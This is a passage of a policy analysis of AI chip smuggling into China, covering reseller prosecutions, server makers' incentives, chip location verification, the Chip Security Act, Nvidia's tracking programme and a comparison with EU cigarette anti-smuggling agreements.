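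Questions about Dell have mostly concerned equipment bearing its name. The Financial Times obtained photographs of racks and packaging marked Dell, Supermicro and Asus when it investigated the Chinese black market for AI chips in July 2025, PC Gamer reported. The newspaper said there was no suggestion that the companies knew about the trade. Dell told Reuters in December 2024 that it requires distributors and resellers to obey export controls and may end its relationship with any that do not.

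The US government had asked Nvidia how its chips were ending up in China. Nvidia then asked Dell and Supermicro to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. Five months later, Huang told Bloomberg there was no evidence of diversion. Prosecutors say Company-1 was sending half a billion dollars' worth of Supermicro servers to China in those same weeks.

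Smugglers can also set up as resellers. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced on 1 October 2026 the arrest of Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer in the City of Industry, California, for allegedly smuggling more than $300m of servers. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176m from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. Payment by a freight company would worry an honest reseller, but the manufacturer would have seen only an American buyer.

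### Who has admitted what

By 1 December 2026, EconoTimes had counted 14 defendants in five US prosecutions, which had led to some guilty pleas and judgments, as well as one ruling that excluded key evidence. The table lists the cases above and the case of the partners whose Thai order failed in 2023. Those partners had approached a California hardware company, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026).

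| Case | Defendants | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, New York | Liaw, Chang, Sun | Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang is at large. Sun pleaded guilty, with sentencing on 8 September 2027 |
| Supermicro servers, Taiwan | Nine people, not officially named | Indicted August 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | Hsu, Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan | Hsu pleaded guilty. Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty by early 2026 |
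| Tampa estate agency | Ho, Li and others | Charged in 2025 |
| Failed Thai orders | Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English | Charged March 2026 |
| EarthMade, California | Lui | Indicted September 2026 |

None of the server makers is a defendant in any of these cases, and neither is Nvidia.

### Why a server maker sees an order differently

In the year to June 2025 Supermicro sold $22bn of equipment and kept about 11% of that as gross profit, the money left after paying for parts and production. Nvidia keeps about 75%. If a proper check on a buyer costs 1% of the price, it uses up about 9% of Supermicro's gross profit on the sale, but little more than 1% of Nvidia's.

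Thin margins should make a server maker more afraid of fines, though. BIS can fine an exporter up to twice the value of an illegal sale, as it did with Applied Materials. Supermicro makes $11 on $100 of servers and risks a $200 fine, so a diverted sale loses money on average if the chance of paying the full fine is above about 6%. The true chance may be lower, because much diversion goes undetected and BIS often settles for less than the maximum.

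Server makers also compete for chips. Gerut notes that Nvidia supplies Supermicro with chips to fill its customers' purchase orders. A server maker that turns an order away may therefore lose the chips to a rival with a buyer waiting. During a shortage, Nvidia loses little by refusing a suspicious customer, but Supermicro may lose the sale to Dell. A server maker with a long order book presumably also has a stronger claim on the next generation of chips, so a large, undemanding buyer in Southeast Asia would be worth more to it than the profit on that buyer's servers.

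Commission gives sales staff a reason to push doubtful orders through, and an executive who runs business development, as Liaw did, is responsible for growth. The indictment alleges such a conflict inside one company, with compliance staff wanting to stop shipments and sales-side managers wanting them to go ahead. If the allegations are true, the Company-1 orders were reckless for the company as a whole, because they risked its relationship with Nvidia for perhaps $275m of gross profit over two years.

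### Nvidia's list of approved customers

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of Asian companies allowed to buy its chips. According to Reuters' *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*, more than half of Nvidia's previous customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, especially neoclouds, had failed the first review, though they could reapply after making changes. Nvidia's staff now visit data centres, check contracts and interview the people who use the chips. Reuters could not verify the report, which was based on three unnamed sources.

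Nvidia tightened its checks after pressure from Washington. Tom's Hardware said the White House urged the visits, and the Financial Times reported that Commerce was providing oversight and political backing. Constantin (2026) writes in *Nvidia builds a white list* that Nvidia "did not do this out of enthusiasm". According to Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, the Supermicro investigations also pushed Nvidia to tighten its checks on AI servers.

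The result suggests that nobody had asked these buyers the review's questions before. It does not mean that half of Nvidia's customers in those countries were smuggling, because a buyer can fail such a review if its contracts are vague or its owners are hard to identify.

Chips were scarce, so dropping these neoclouds probably cost Nvidia little. Most of the loss fell on the neoclouds, including any that were honest but too small to have good paperwork.

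In late November, a week after BIS's new licence rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to AFP's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Two of those partners, Dell and Supermicro, told customers that Nvidia would not let the orders ship, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with the rule, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

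### Cutting off supply and prosecuting

Nvidia can act against a reseller much faster than a prosecutor can. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around 2024, the indictment came in March 2026, and Liaw will not be in court again until May 2027. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop. Nvidia can stop supplying a distributor in Taipei immediately, without proof or jurisdiction, whereas American prosecutors have not managed to bring Steven Chang to court and Taiwanese prosecutors have to charge smugglers with forgery.

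Losing Nvidia as a supplier would also cost Supermicro more than a fine. The maximum civil penalty on $510m of illegal sales would be about $1bn, or five months of Supermicro's gross profit. Most of Supermicro's sales are AI servers, built largely around Nvidia's chips, so a cutoff would cost it more than that within a year, and the losses would continue for as long as Nvidia withheld its chips. Gerut reports that investors worried about a cutoff after the arrests.

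Nvidia had this power in 2024 and 2025 but did not stop Company-1. It asked the server makers to do the spot checks, and when Supermicro checked Company-1, Supermicro's staff allegedly counted replicas. Nvidia also does not appear to have cut Supermicro off after the indictment, since Supermicro still had orders that could be halted in November. Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep Supermicro. It benefits when several server makers compete to sell its chips at thin margins, and dropping one would strand customers and strengthen Dell. Supermicro has also not been convicted of anything. Nvidia has been much more willing to drop small neoclouds, which it can easily replace.

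Prosecutors, unlike suppliers, can seize phones, read messages and offer a lighter sentence in exchange for testimony, as they may have done with Sun. Cutting off a customer gives Nvidia no new information and may leave it with less, because a customer it no longer supplies has no reason to let inspectors in. Prosecutors can also punish the individuals who gain from an illegal sale. A salesperson whose company loses its chip supply can find another job, but one convicted of conspiring to break export controls faces up to 20 years in prison.

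The timing suggests that Nvidia's checks depended on the prosecutors. Prosecutors charged the Supermicro defendants in March, BIS issued its guidance in May, and the approved-customer list became public in July. Nvidia already had power over its resellers, but without the cases and the prospect of stricter rules it would have had no new reason to use that power more. More prosecutions should therefore improve Nvidia's checks. The administration has asked for $450m and 1,077 posts for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Gerut says would double its workforce on export controls. Grunewald also supports a bill to reward people who report violations, possibly with a share of the penalty. The reward would give a server maker's compliance officer a reason to call BIS when a senior colleague lifts a hold.

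## Location checks on chips: from opposition to adoption

The replica servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case could pass an inspection because inspectors count machines. They would fail a check made over the network, because the chip itself has to respond. In May 2025 members of Congress proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Nvidia and its trade association resisted for a year and a half, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia imposed a version of the checks on some of its customers.

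### Timing a signed reply

Satellite positioning is of little use for finding AI chips because its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Engineers prefer to measure a chip's distance by timing its replies. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes the method. A trusted computer at a known place, called the landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves that the reply comes from that chip, and the server records how long the exchange took. If each message contains a fresh random number, nobody can prepare the reply beforehand.

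Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered no more than about 2,000 km out and back, so the chip can be no more than about 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make light travel faster through a cable, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves almost nothing. Because a smuggler could relay signals by radio, which travels faster through air, at about 300 km per millisecond, a cautious checker would use that speed and take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km.

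Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The fastest possible reply through fibre takes 3 milliseconds, and an ordinary one might take 8. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre or 13 by radio. If the checker accepts only replies that take less than 12 milliseconds, the chip in Kuala Lumpur passes and any chip in mainland China fails.

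Using several landmarks can narrow down a chip's location. The former engineer Tim Fist expects timing to place a chip in the right country, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either level of accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

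Transformer reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Google's parent company reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

### What timing cannot show

A timing check doesn't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents servers in Kuala Lumpur, the chips pass every time because they are where they should be. The check also can't reliably distinguish between data centres a few miles apart, so it would miss a sale from an approved company to an unapproved one across town.

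A chip that stops responding to location checks may be in Shenzhen, or it may be broken, switched off or on a network kept offline for security. The number of unresponsive chips can still reveal large-scale smuggling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer has 40,000 chips and ships 4,000 of them to China in one month. Meta's training figures would imply only about 300 failures a month among 40,000 chips, even on the pessimistic assumption that every GPU fault ruins a chip, so the excess would be obvious. A smuggler who sold a few dozen a month and reported them broken might escape notice, unless the chip seller required broken chips to be returned.

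The check also depends on the secret key. Anyone who extracted it from a chip could use a small computer in Malaysia to sign the replies while the chip worked in China. Voltgrid News, citing the technology site Tech Times, reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be. But each chip has its own key, so unless they found a flaw common to all the chips, they would have to repeat the work for each one. That would make bulk smuggling slower and more expensive, though a state might still be able to extract the keys of chips it badly wanted.

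### The Chip Security Act

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties followed on 15 May with a bill that would make companies such as Nvidia build location verification into their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Two days later, Huang told Bloomberg that there was no evidence of diversion. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* pointed out that the bill would have tested that claim. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location features on advanced chips.

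The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a longer version in March 2026. On 28 June Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who led the House bill, submitted the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years.

The June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Secretary 210 days to report on which checks are practical and affordable, and a year to require some kind of check on every advanced data-centre chip exported or moved within a foreign country. Acceptable methods would include the timing check, a periodic audit at the customer's site, and a regular declaration by an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that all its chips are accounted for. An American company could use the declaration only if it kept continuous control of the chips. Commerce could also accept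 other methods that gave it "significant confidence", and could set different rules for different regions and companies.

That choice is convenient for Microsoft or Amazon, which could simply vouch for their own data centres abroad. Audits would suit a government whose computers are cut off from the internet. But Commerce could satisfy the law with audits alone, and the Supermicro replicas allegedly passed an audit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, reasonably objects that the audits are "periodic". Unless inspectors arrive at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do, a customer has time to move whatever it wants to hide.

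Commerce would also gain the power to record where each exported chip is and who uses it, and to require designers, sellers and distributors to supply that information. Rehman would require Commerce to keep the record, partly because inspectors could use it to verify compliance with a future AI treaty.

The requirements weakened as the bill moved through Congress. Rehman compared the first two versions, and Huizenga's text shows a further change:

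| | Bill of May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Defence amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within a year | Within a year |
| Reports to BIS when a check fails | Compulsory within 180 days | Compulsory within a year | Optional |
| Study of stronger checks | Within a year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Commerce's duty after that study | Must require suitable ones | May require them | May require them |

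Under the two later timetables, stronger checks might not arrive until about four years after the Act became law. The March version required Commerce to secure chips "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version required this only as far as Commerce's own report recommended, so a reluctant Secretary could limit the duty by recommending little. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

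Several limits in the June text answer complaints from the industry. Under these clauses, the Act cannot be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let somebody turn the chip off remotely, or "geofencing", which would stop the chip working outside an approved area. Nor does it direct the department to require hardware changes or to apply the checks to chips inside the United States. The clauses do not ban any of these measures, and another clause leaves Commerce's existing powers over exports unchanged.

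By mid-July 2026 senators were preparing to add the Act to their own version of the defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of chips like Blackwell to China, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking machines. China's embassy objected to "inserting negative content about China", according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

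Tim Scott first endorsed the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says his was the last approval the bills needed to go into the package. As of 4 December, the Act was not yet law and congressional leaders had not released the final text, so nobody outside the negotiations knew whether it followed the June version.

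### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia made its fullest public objection in August 2025, in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips had none of these things and never should. He argued that a hidden control is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments will eventually find, no matter who controlled it first.

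Reber's example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993, with officials holding spare keys. Within a year, a researcher found a way to evade the government's access, and buyers avoided the chip anyway. He also rejected a comparison with phones that owners can locate or wipe remotely, saying that those features are optional and controlled by the owner.

Supporters of the Act reply that it doesn't contain what Reber was attacking. The landmark server identifies which chip answered and measures how quickly. It has no access to the data the chip is processing, and it can't switch the chip off. Transformer noted that neither the timing method nor the Act requires a kill switch or a backdoor.

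Reber's worry had some basis, though. In May 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who sponsored the House bill, was also planning legislation to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. In November 2026 he said he would propose the following year that advanced chips connect only after verifying a valid licence. A company that expects compulsory location checks to lead to compulsory licences has a reason to oppose the checks even if they are harmless by themselves.

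Security engineers also worry that any mandatory system would add weaknesses. New firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, can contain bugs. Government mandates have created weaknesses before. In 2024 hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into American phone companies and reportedly reached the systems they maintain for court-ordered wiretaps. The central record of chips would also be a target, because a spy who stole it would learn which companies and governments run the most computing power, and where.

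Supporters answer that the sensitive parts already exist. Nvidia's chips can sign statements about their identity and report on their own condition, so a timing check would add a fairly small piece of software. The Act would also make Commerce study new vulnerabilities before it demanded stronger checks. This answers the concern about firmware well, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about a record of chip locations. Large data centres are hard to hide, and a spy would value a list of users more than a list of locations, so Commerce would do better to keep the two lists separate.

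### Feasibility and cost

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes Nvidia, and TechNet, another industry association, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider requirements they called "burdensome". They wanted a full review of feasibility and technical standards first, and warned that the Act might cost too much without stopping smugglers. In March 2026 the SIA opposed the Act again, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

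The technology was untested in the sense that nobody had run timing checks on millions of chips belonging to thousands of owners. But a company can't test it at that scale without deploying it widely, which the associations opposed. They could have proposed a trial on one generation of chips or in one country.

The claim that location checks are "potentially infeasible" is harder to defend. Three months before the SIA's March statement, Nvidia had announced software that could identify which country a chip was in. Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he told MIT Technology Review, but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) cautions that this is one lawmaker's account and that Nvidia did not respond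 to requests to confirm it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff had been working with Foster on the technical details. Foster never asked them why Nvidia wasn't tracking its chips voluntarily.

Critics of the first bill also said that 180 days was far too short, because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI and funds Transformer's publisher, replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. If so, most of the work is in software. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Erich Grunewald works, thought six months might be enough.

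The same institute estimated that a firmware update might cost less than $1m, and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5m to $12.5m a year in total. Nvidia takes in $12.5m of revenue in about a quarter of an hour. These figures leave out the cost of following up on chips that fail a check or stop responding, which is probably the larger expense because it takes staff. Even so, a company of Nvidia's size would need to give numbers to argue that the checks cost too much, and the trade associations' public complaints were mostly about principle and process.

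In October 2026 MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether its tracking software could prevent smuggling. Nvidia replied that governments and media had found only "insignificant diversion", a "drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power. That may be accurate for the smuggling that governments and reporters have documented. But if Epoch AI's far higher estimate is anywhere near right, most smuggling is undocumented, which is a reason for better checks.

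### China's summons and buyers' trust

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia had regained permission to sell only about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Reber's post came five days after the summons, so he was writing for Chinese customers as well as for Congress.

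The summons shifted the argument from security to sales. Suspicion of a backdoor is enough for a foreign customer to choose another supplier, and an American law requiring tracking would create that suspicion. Transformer described a broader worry, that foreign governments might abandon American technology for Huawei's and leave the United States with well-tracked chips that few people buy. The legal-market term in the seller's calculation represents this risk, which was Nvidia's most serious commercial objection.

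There are several reasons to doubt that location checks would drive buyers away from American chip sellers. A requirement that applies to every American seller doesn't help AMD take customers from Nvidia. Huawei would be the most likely to gain, but it makes so few advanced AI chips that a buyer who left in protest would have trouble finding replacements. The waiver in the Act would apply if foreign chips became a real alternative. Beijing also had reasons besides tracking to discourage the H20, including its wish to build up Chinese suppliers, and Chinese owners of smuggled chips obviously dislike tracking.

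Buyers outside China differ in how much they would mind location checks. An ordinary neocloud in Malaysia already reports to its lenders, insurers and landlords, and a message confirming that its servers are in Malaysia reveals little. A buyer that plans to send chips to Shenzhen would object strongly, and Nvidia should be glad to lose it. The hard cases are governments that buy chips for their own use and don't want American officials to hold a list of those chips. Nvidia's fear of losing these customers seems reasonable, and audits on terms agreed in advance would probably suit them better than a constant location signal.

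### Optional software

Nvidia announced the software later called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, the same month as the Operation Gatekeeper announcement. In its headline, Nvidia described it as "opt-in" software for managing groups of data-centre chips and did not mention smuggling. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could stop diversion.

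According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system estimates chips' locations from data the servers report about themselves and from communication delays. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia pitched it in May 2026 as a free, open-source service that lets owners see all their chips on a map, monitor the chips' health and confirm cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them.

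The software met Reber's test because the owner chose it and controlled it. It was close to useless against smugglers, since no smuggler would install it. Optional tracking can still help a seller that treats refusal as a warning sign, because honest customers then have a reason to install it and those who refuse stand out. Nvidia doesn't seem to have used the software that way at first.

Nvidia moved toward location checks during 2026. By early November, after the mid-year customer checks, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported a claim that cloud companies in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

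### The remote-access rule and the November programme

Location software would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips, which BIS sought to restrict with its rule of 19 November 2026. The rule limits what a data centre may supply to Chinese-headquartered customers to 12,000,000 TPP, the computing power of about 330 Blackwells, or fewer than five racks of 72. A large AI developer would need many times that number. To know whether a data centre is under the limit, a seller needs to see the data centre's rental contracts and know who owns its customers, and no signal from a chip provides either.

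The rule's list of five countries with a high risk of diversion created a new problem for honest buyers there. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the rules might end up "vilifying an entire region", though he supports weeding out bad buyers.

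Nvidia announced its own programme eleven days after the rule took effect. Under it, neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. It also said it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide, and asked Congress to give the rule a basis in legislation, which would make it harder for a court or a later administration to undo.

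Nvidia created or strengthened three posts. A chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board. A vice president for global intelligence and national security will lead a team that assesses the risk of products, services and customers. The existing chief security officer will now report directly to Huang. Nvidia was still looking at outside candidates for the compliance job. On 17 November, while Huang was out of office, its board had set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee.

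The reporting lines to the board may matter more than the titles. Huang had kept his relationship with Alice Huang from the board, and a compliance officer who reported only to him would have had no one else to tell about doubts over her company. The compliance officer can now report a suspicious customer to the directors without going through him, but has to be willing to do so.

### Whom the requirement misses

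Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is less than a quarter of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no total for the chips it has sold, so the share the tool covers cannot be calculated. Nvidia also gave no starting date, list of chip models or penalty for neoclouds that refuse. According to Voltgrid News, the announcement did not specify whether BIS will receive any data outside an audit.

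Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports, which Nvidia says work only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, according to Tech Times. But many of the smuggling allegations involve the older H100s and H200s. The timing demonstration on H100s suggests that Nvidia could extend some kind of check to these chips, but it would have to develop the software and persuade existing owners to install it.

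The requirement also applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. The buyers on paper in the Houston, Tampa and California cases were all American companies, so none would have had to install anything. Smugglers can see from the November announcement that an American front company is now safer than a Malaysian one. The Chip Security Act leaves a similar gap because it covers only chips going abroad. But chips that shipped everywhere with the same firmware would be easier to trace after an illegal export.

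The requirement would have covered Megaspeed because it is a Singapore neocloud. If its machines had been reporting their locations in 2025, those in boxes that inspectors couldn't open would have shown up as serial numbers with no location reports. This works only if Nvidia knows the serial number of every chip the customer holds, including those bought through server makers such as Aivres, so the server makers would have to report their sales too.

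### The pressures that changed first

Between May 2025 and November 2026, the consequences of refusing location checks became more serious, while the technology changed little. Nvidia's chips could already sign replies, and the H100 demonstration was public by the autumn of 2025.

The prosecutions and BIS's guidance seem to have pushed Nvidia into stricter customer checks by mid-2026. By July the Chip Security Act was also heading for inclusion in a bill that Congress always passes, so Nvidia could either adopt its own version of the checks or wait for Commerce to write one.

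After the scandal in November, Republicans who had left the subject to a few senators began to promise tighter controls. Talking Points Memo called this shift important in *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Nvidia published its programme on 30 November, a convenient date because the House committees questioned Huang the next day. Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (2026).

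Senator Jim Banks made the point more bluntly at the hearing three days later. He said Nvidia had spent $5m and hired dozens of lobbyists against one of his bills the year before, "and now you're saying you're for it?" That bill was the GAIN AI Act, a different measure that Nvidia, with White House backing, had helped keep out of the 2025 defence bill. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks put to him.

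A less visible commercial change was probably as important. In 2025 a location check threatened Nvidia's H20 sales, because Beijing might use it as a reason to turn buyers away. By late November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue from them, so it had few sales there left to lose to a tracking scandal. Most of what it still sold to Chinese customers was other products, which the neocloud requirement doesn't cover.

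Meanwhile, diversion had begun to close markets that Nvidia did want. Server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries had just stopped, and buyers there now had to convince BIS that their chips would not be diverted. Tracking could help them do so. Rudometkin said his company would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped it win approval. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, Commerce could recommend looser export limits for countries whose chips have location checks.

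The seller had therefore come to see checks as a way it might recover profit on legal sales, at least in Southeast Asia, rather than lose it. That is a better reason to expect Nvidia to keep the requirement than anything Huang told the Senate. But the profit will return only if BIS grants licences faster to customers who can be traced, and BIS has not said that it will. Until it does, or Congress passes the Act, Nvidia alone decides when the requirement starts and what happens to a neocloud that ignores it.

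## Cigarette makers made to pay for smuggling

Nvidia's tracking requirement is a voluntary promise, and such promises did little in the cigarette trade. The British manufacturer Gallaher signed a memorandum with customs in 2002, promising to help prevent smuggling, but officers seized 690 million of its cigarettes between then and 2006. A judge later asked the head of customs enforcement whether he could have told the company what to do, and he answered, "We had no power." The exchange appears in *Progress in combating cigarette smuggling* (2008), a study by the tobacco-control researchers Joossens and Raw.

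In 2004 the European Union tried a stronger measure, a binding contract that required Philip Morris International (PMI), which makes Marlboro, to pay whenever European customs officers seized a large load of its genuine cigarettes, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

### How untaxed exports came back

Governments tax cigarettes where smokers buy them, so a container bound for another country leaves the factory untaxed. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, estimates the tax on a container of 10 million cigarettes at about €2m. A smuggler who buys a container for export and sells the cigarettes in a high-tax country can undercut the shops and still make a large profit.

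In the 1990s, many American cigarettes were smuggled into Italy. Traders ordered them from the manufacturer and shipped them to Antwerp, where goods in transit to a third country owed no tax. The containers then changed hands and countries several times, which hid the owner. They ended up in warehouses in Montenegro, and speedboats carried the cigarettes across the Adriatic at night.

Cigarette makers were paid at the first sale even if the cigarettes were later smuggled, just as Nvidia and the server makers are paid for their products. They could also gain more from smuggling than a chip company does in a shortage, because a tobacco company can always make more cigarettes, and people smoke more when untaxed ones are cheaper. According to *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system*, a 2018 paper, companies also used smuggling to enter closed markets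 and to argue against tobacco taxes.

### What the manufacturers knew

British customs believed that in 2000–01 smugglers brought back into Britain as many as 65% of the 12 billion Regal and Superkings cigarettes that Imperial Tobacco exported. Both brands sold mainly in Britain, yet in two years Imperial sent 934 million of them to Kaliningrad, a Russian territory of 430,000 people. That is more than 2,000 cigarettes per resident.

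In 2002 a parliamentary committee asked Imperial's chief executive about similar exports to Latvia. He said Latvia was a hub for Eastern Europe. Asked why sales there had then collapsed, he replied, "We discontinued supply", because the cigarettes were coming back to Britain. One member told him that Imperial's managers were either "crooks" or "stupid". Imperial stopped almost all exports of the two brands to the places customs had questioned, and yearly seizures of those brands fell from over a billion cigarettes to under five million by 2006–07. The company could evidently cut off much of the smuggling by refusing orders.

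Other evidence shows more directly what companies knew. Kenneth Clarke, a former health minister who was deputy chairman of British American Tobacco (BAT), wrote in 2000 that where governments failed to act, the company worked on the basis that its brands would be available "in the smuggled as well as the legitimate market". He maintained that this was lawful. Lawsuits had by then forced BAT to open its files, and *Key to the Future* (Lee and Collin, 2006) used them to trace a smuggling trade into China worth billions of dollars. *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco*, a commentary on that study, reports that 25% of profits came from cigarettes smuggled to China, a trade referred to by the code word "transit".

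In Canada, two companies pleaded guilty in 2008 to helping people sell untaxed cigarettes between 1989 and 1994, and agreed to pay C$1.15bn in fines and settlements. Canadian makers had been exporting their brands to New York State, where hardly anyone smoked them, and smugglers had been bringing them back into Canada.

### The 2004 agreement

The European Community sued Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds in New York in November 2000, accusing them of running a global smuggling scheme, and ten member states joined the case. A judge dismissed the smuggling claims in 2002 under the revenue rule, an old doctrine that lets American courts decline to enforce another country's tax claims. An appeals court upheld the decision in January 2004.

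PMI settled six months later anyway. Some claims could have been brought again, and the company had a large legal cigarette business in Europe to protect. Smuggled Marlboros also competed with taxed ones. When smuggling into southern Italy declined, legal sales of foreign cigarettes in the region around Naples rose 121% in two years.

PMI admitted no liability, and the governments gave up their civil claims over its past conduct. Its chief executive, Andre Calantzopoulos, spoke of "the common enemy of counterfeit and contraband cigarettes", according to The Irish Times' *EU, Philip Morris in €1bn legal settlement*. The company agreed to pay about $1.25bn over 12 years, of which some $250m went on legal fees. The annual payments did not depend on how many cigarettes customs seized, so they gave PMI no extra reason to prevent further smuggling.

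The seizure payments did. The European Commission's *Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement and General Release* (2004) set them out as follows:

- If a member state seized at least 50,000 genuine PMI cigarettes in one load, the company owed all the tax and duty that legal sale would have brought in.
- Once seizures passed 90 million cigarettes in a calendar year, it owed a further four times that amount on each additional load. Ninety million was the yearly average for 2001 and 2002.
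- Governments did not have to prove fault, and PMI had to pay even if it had followed every rule in the contract.
- It owed nothing for cigarettes that it could show thieves had stolen, or that a shop had sold with the tax paid.

PMI could sell only to customers it had investigated and approved, and only in amounts that matched legal demand in the intended market, which would have ruled out exports like Imperial's to Kaliningrad. It put a scannable code on every case of 10,000 cigarettes, and later on many cartons and some packs. For each seizure it had to tell OLAF where the cigarettes were made and who first bought them, so a customer whose goods kept turning up would stand out.

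### Whether the payments were large enough

A seizure payment was usually several times PMI's profit on the same cigarettes, according to the European Commission's *Technical Assessment of the Experiences with Applying the Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement* (2016). But customs officers catch perhaps 10% of what smugglers move, and probably less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that PMI earns €1 on each carton, owes €5 for each carton seized, and loses 10 cartons in every 100 to customs. On 100 smuggled cartons it earns €100 and pays €50, leaving a profit of €50. Above the yearly limit it owes €25 for each seized carton, so it pays €250 and loses €150.

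PMI never reached the limit. That could mean the threat worked, or the limit was too high to matter. In 2014 the parties formally raised it to 450 million cigarettes, as part of a change that let newer member states claim payments. After that, the higher rate was very unlikely to apply.

The company paid €68.2m for seizures up to February 2016, roughly what it took in on a single day in 2014.

### The dispute over the results

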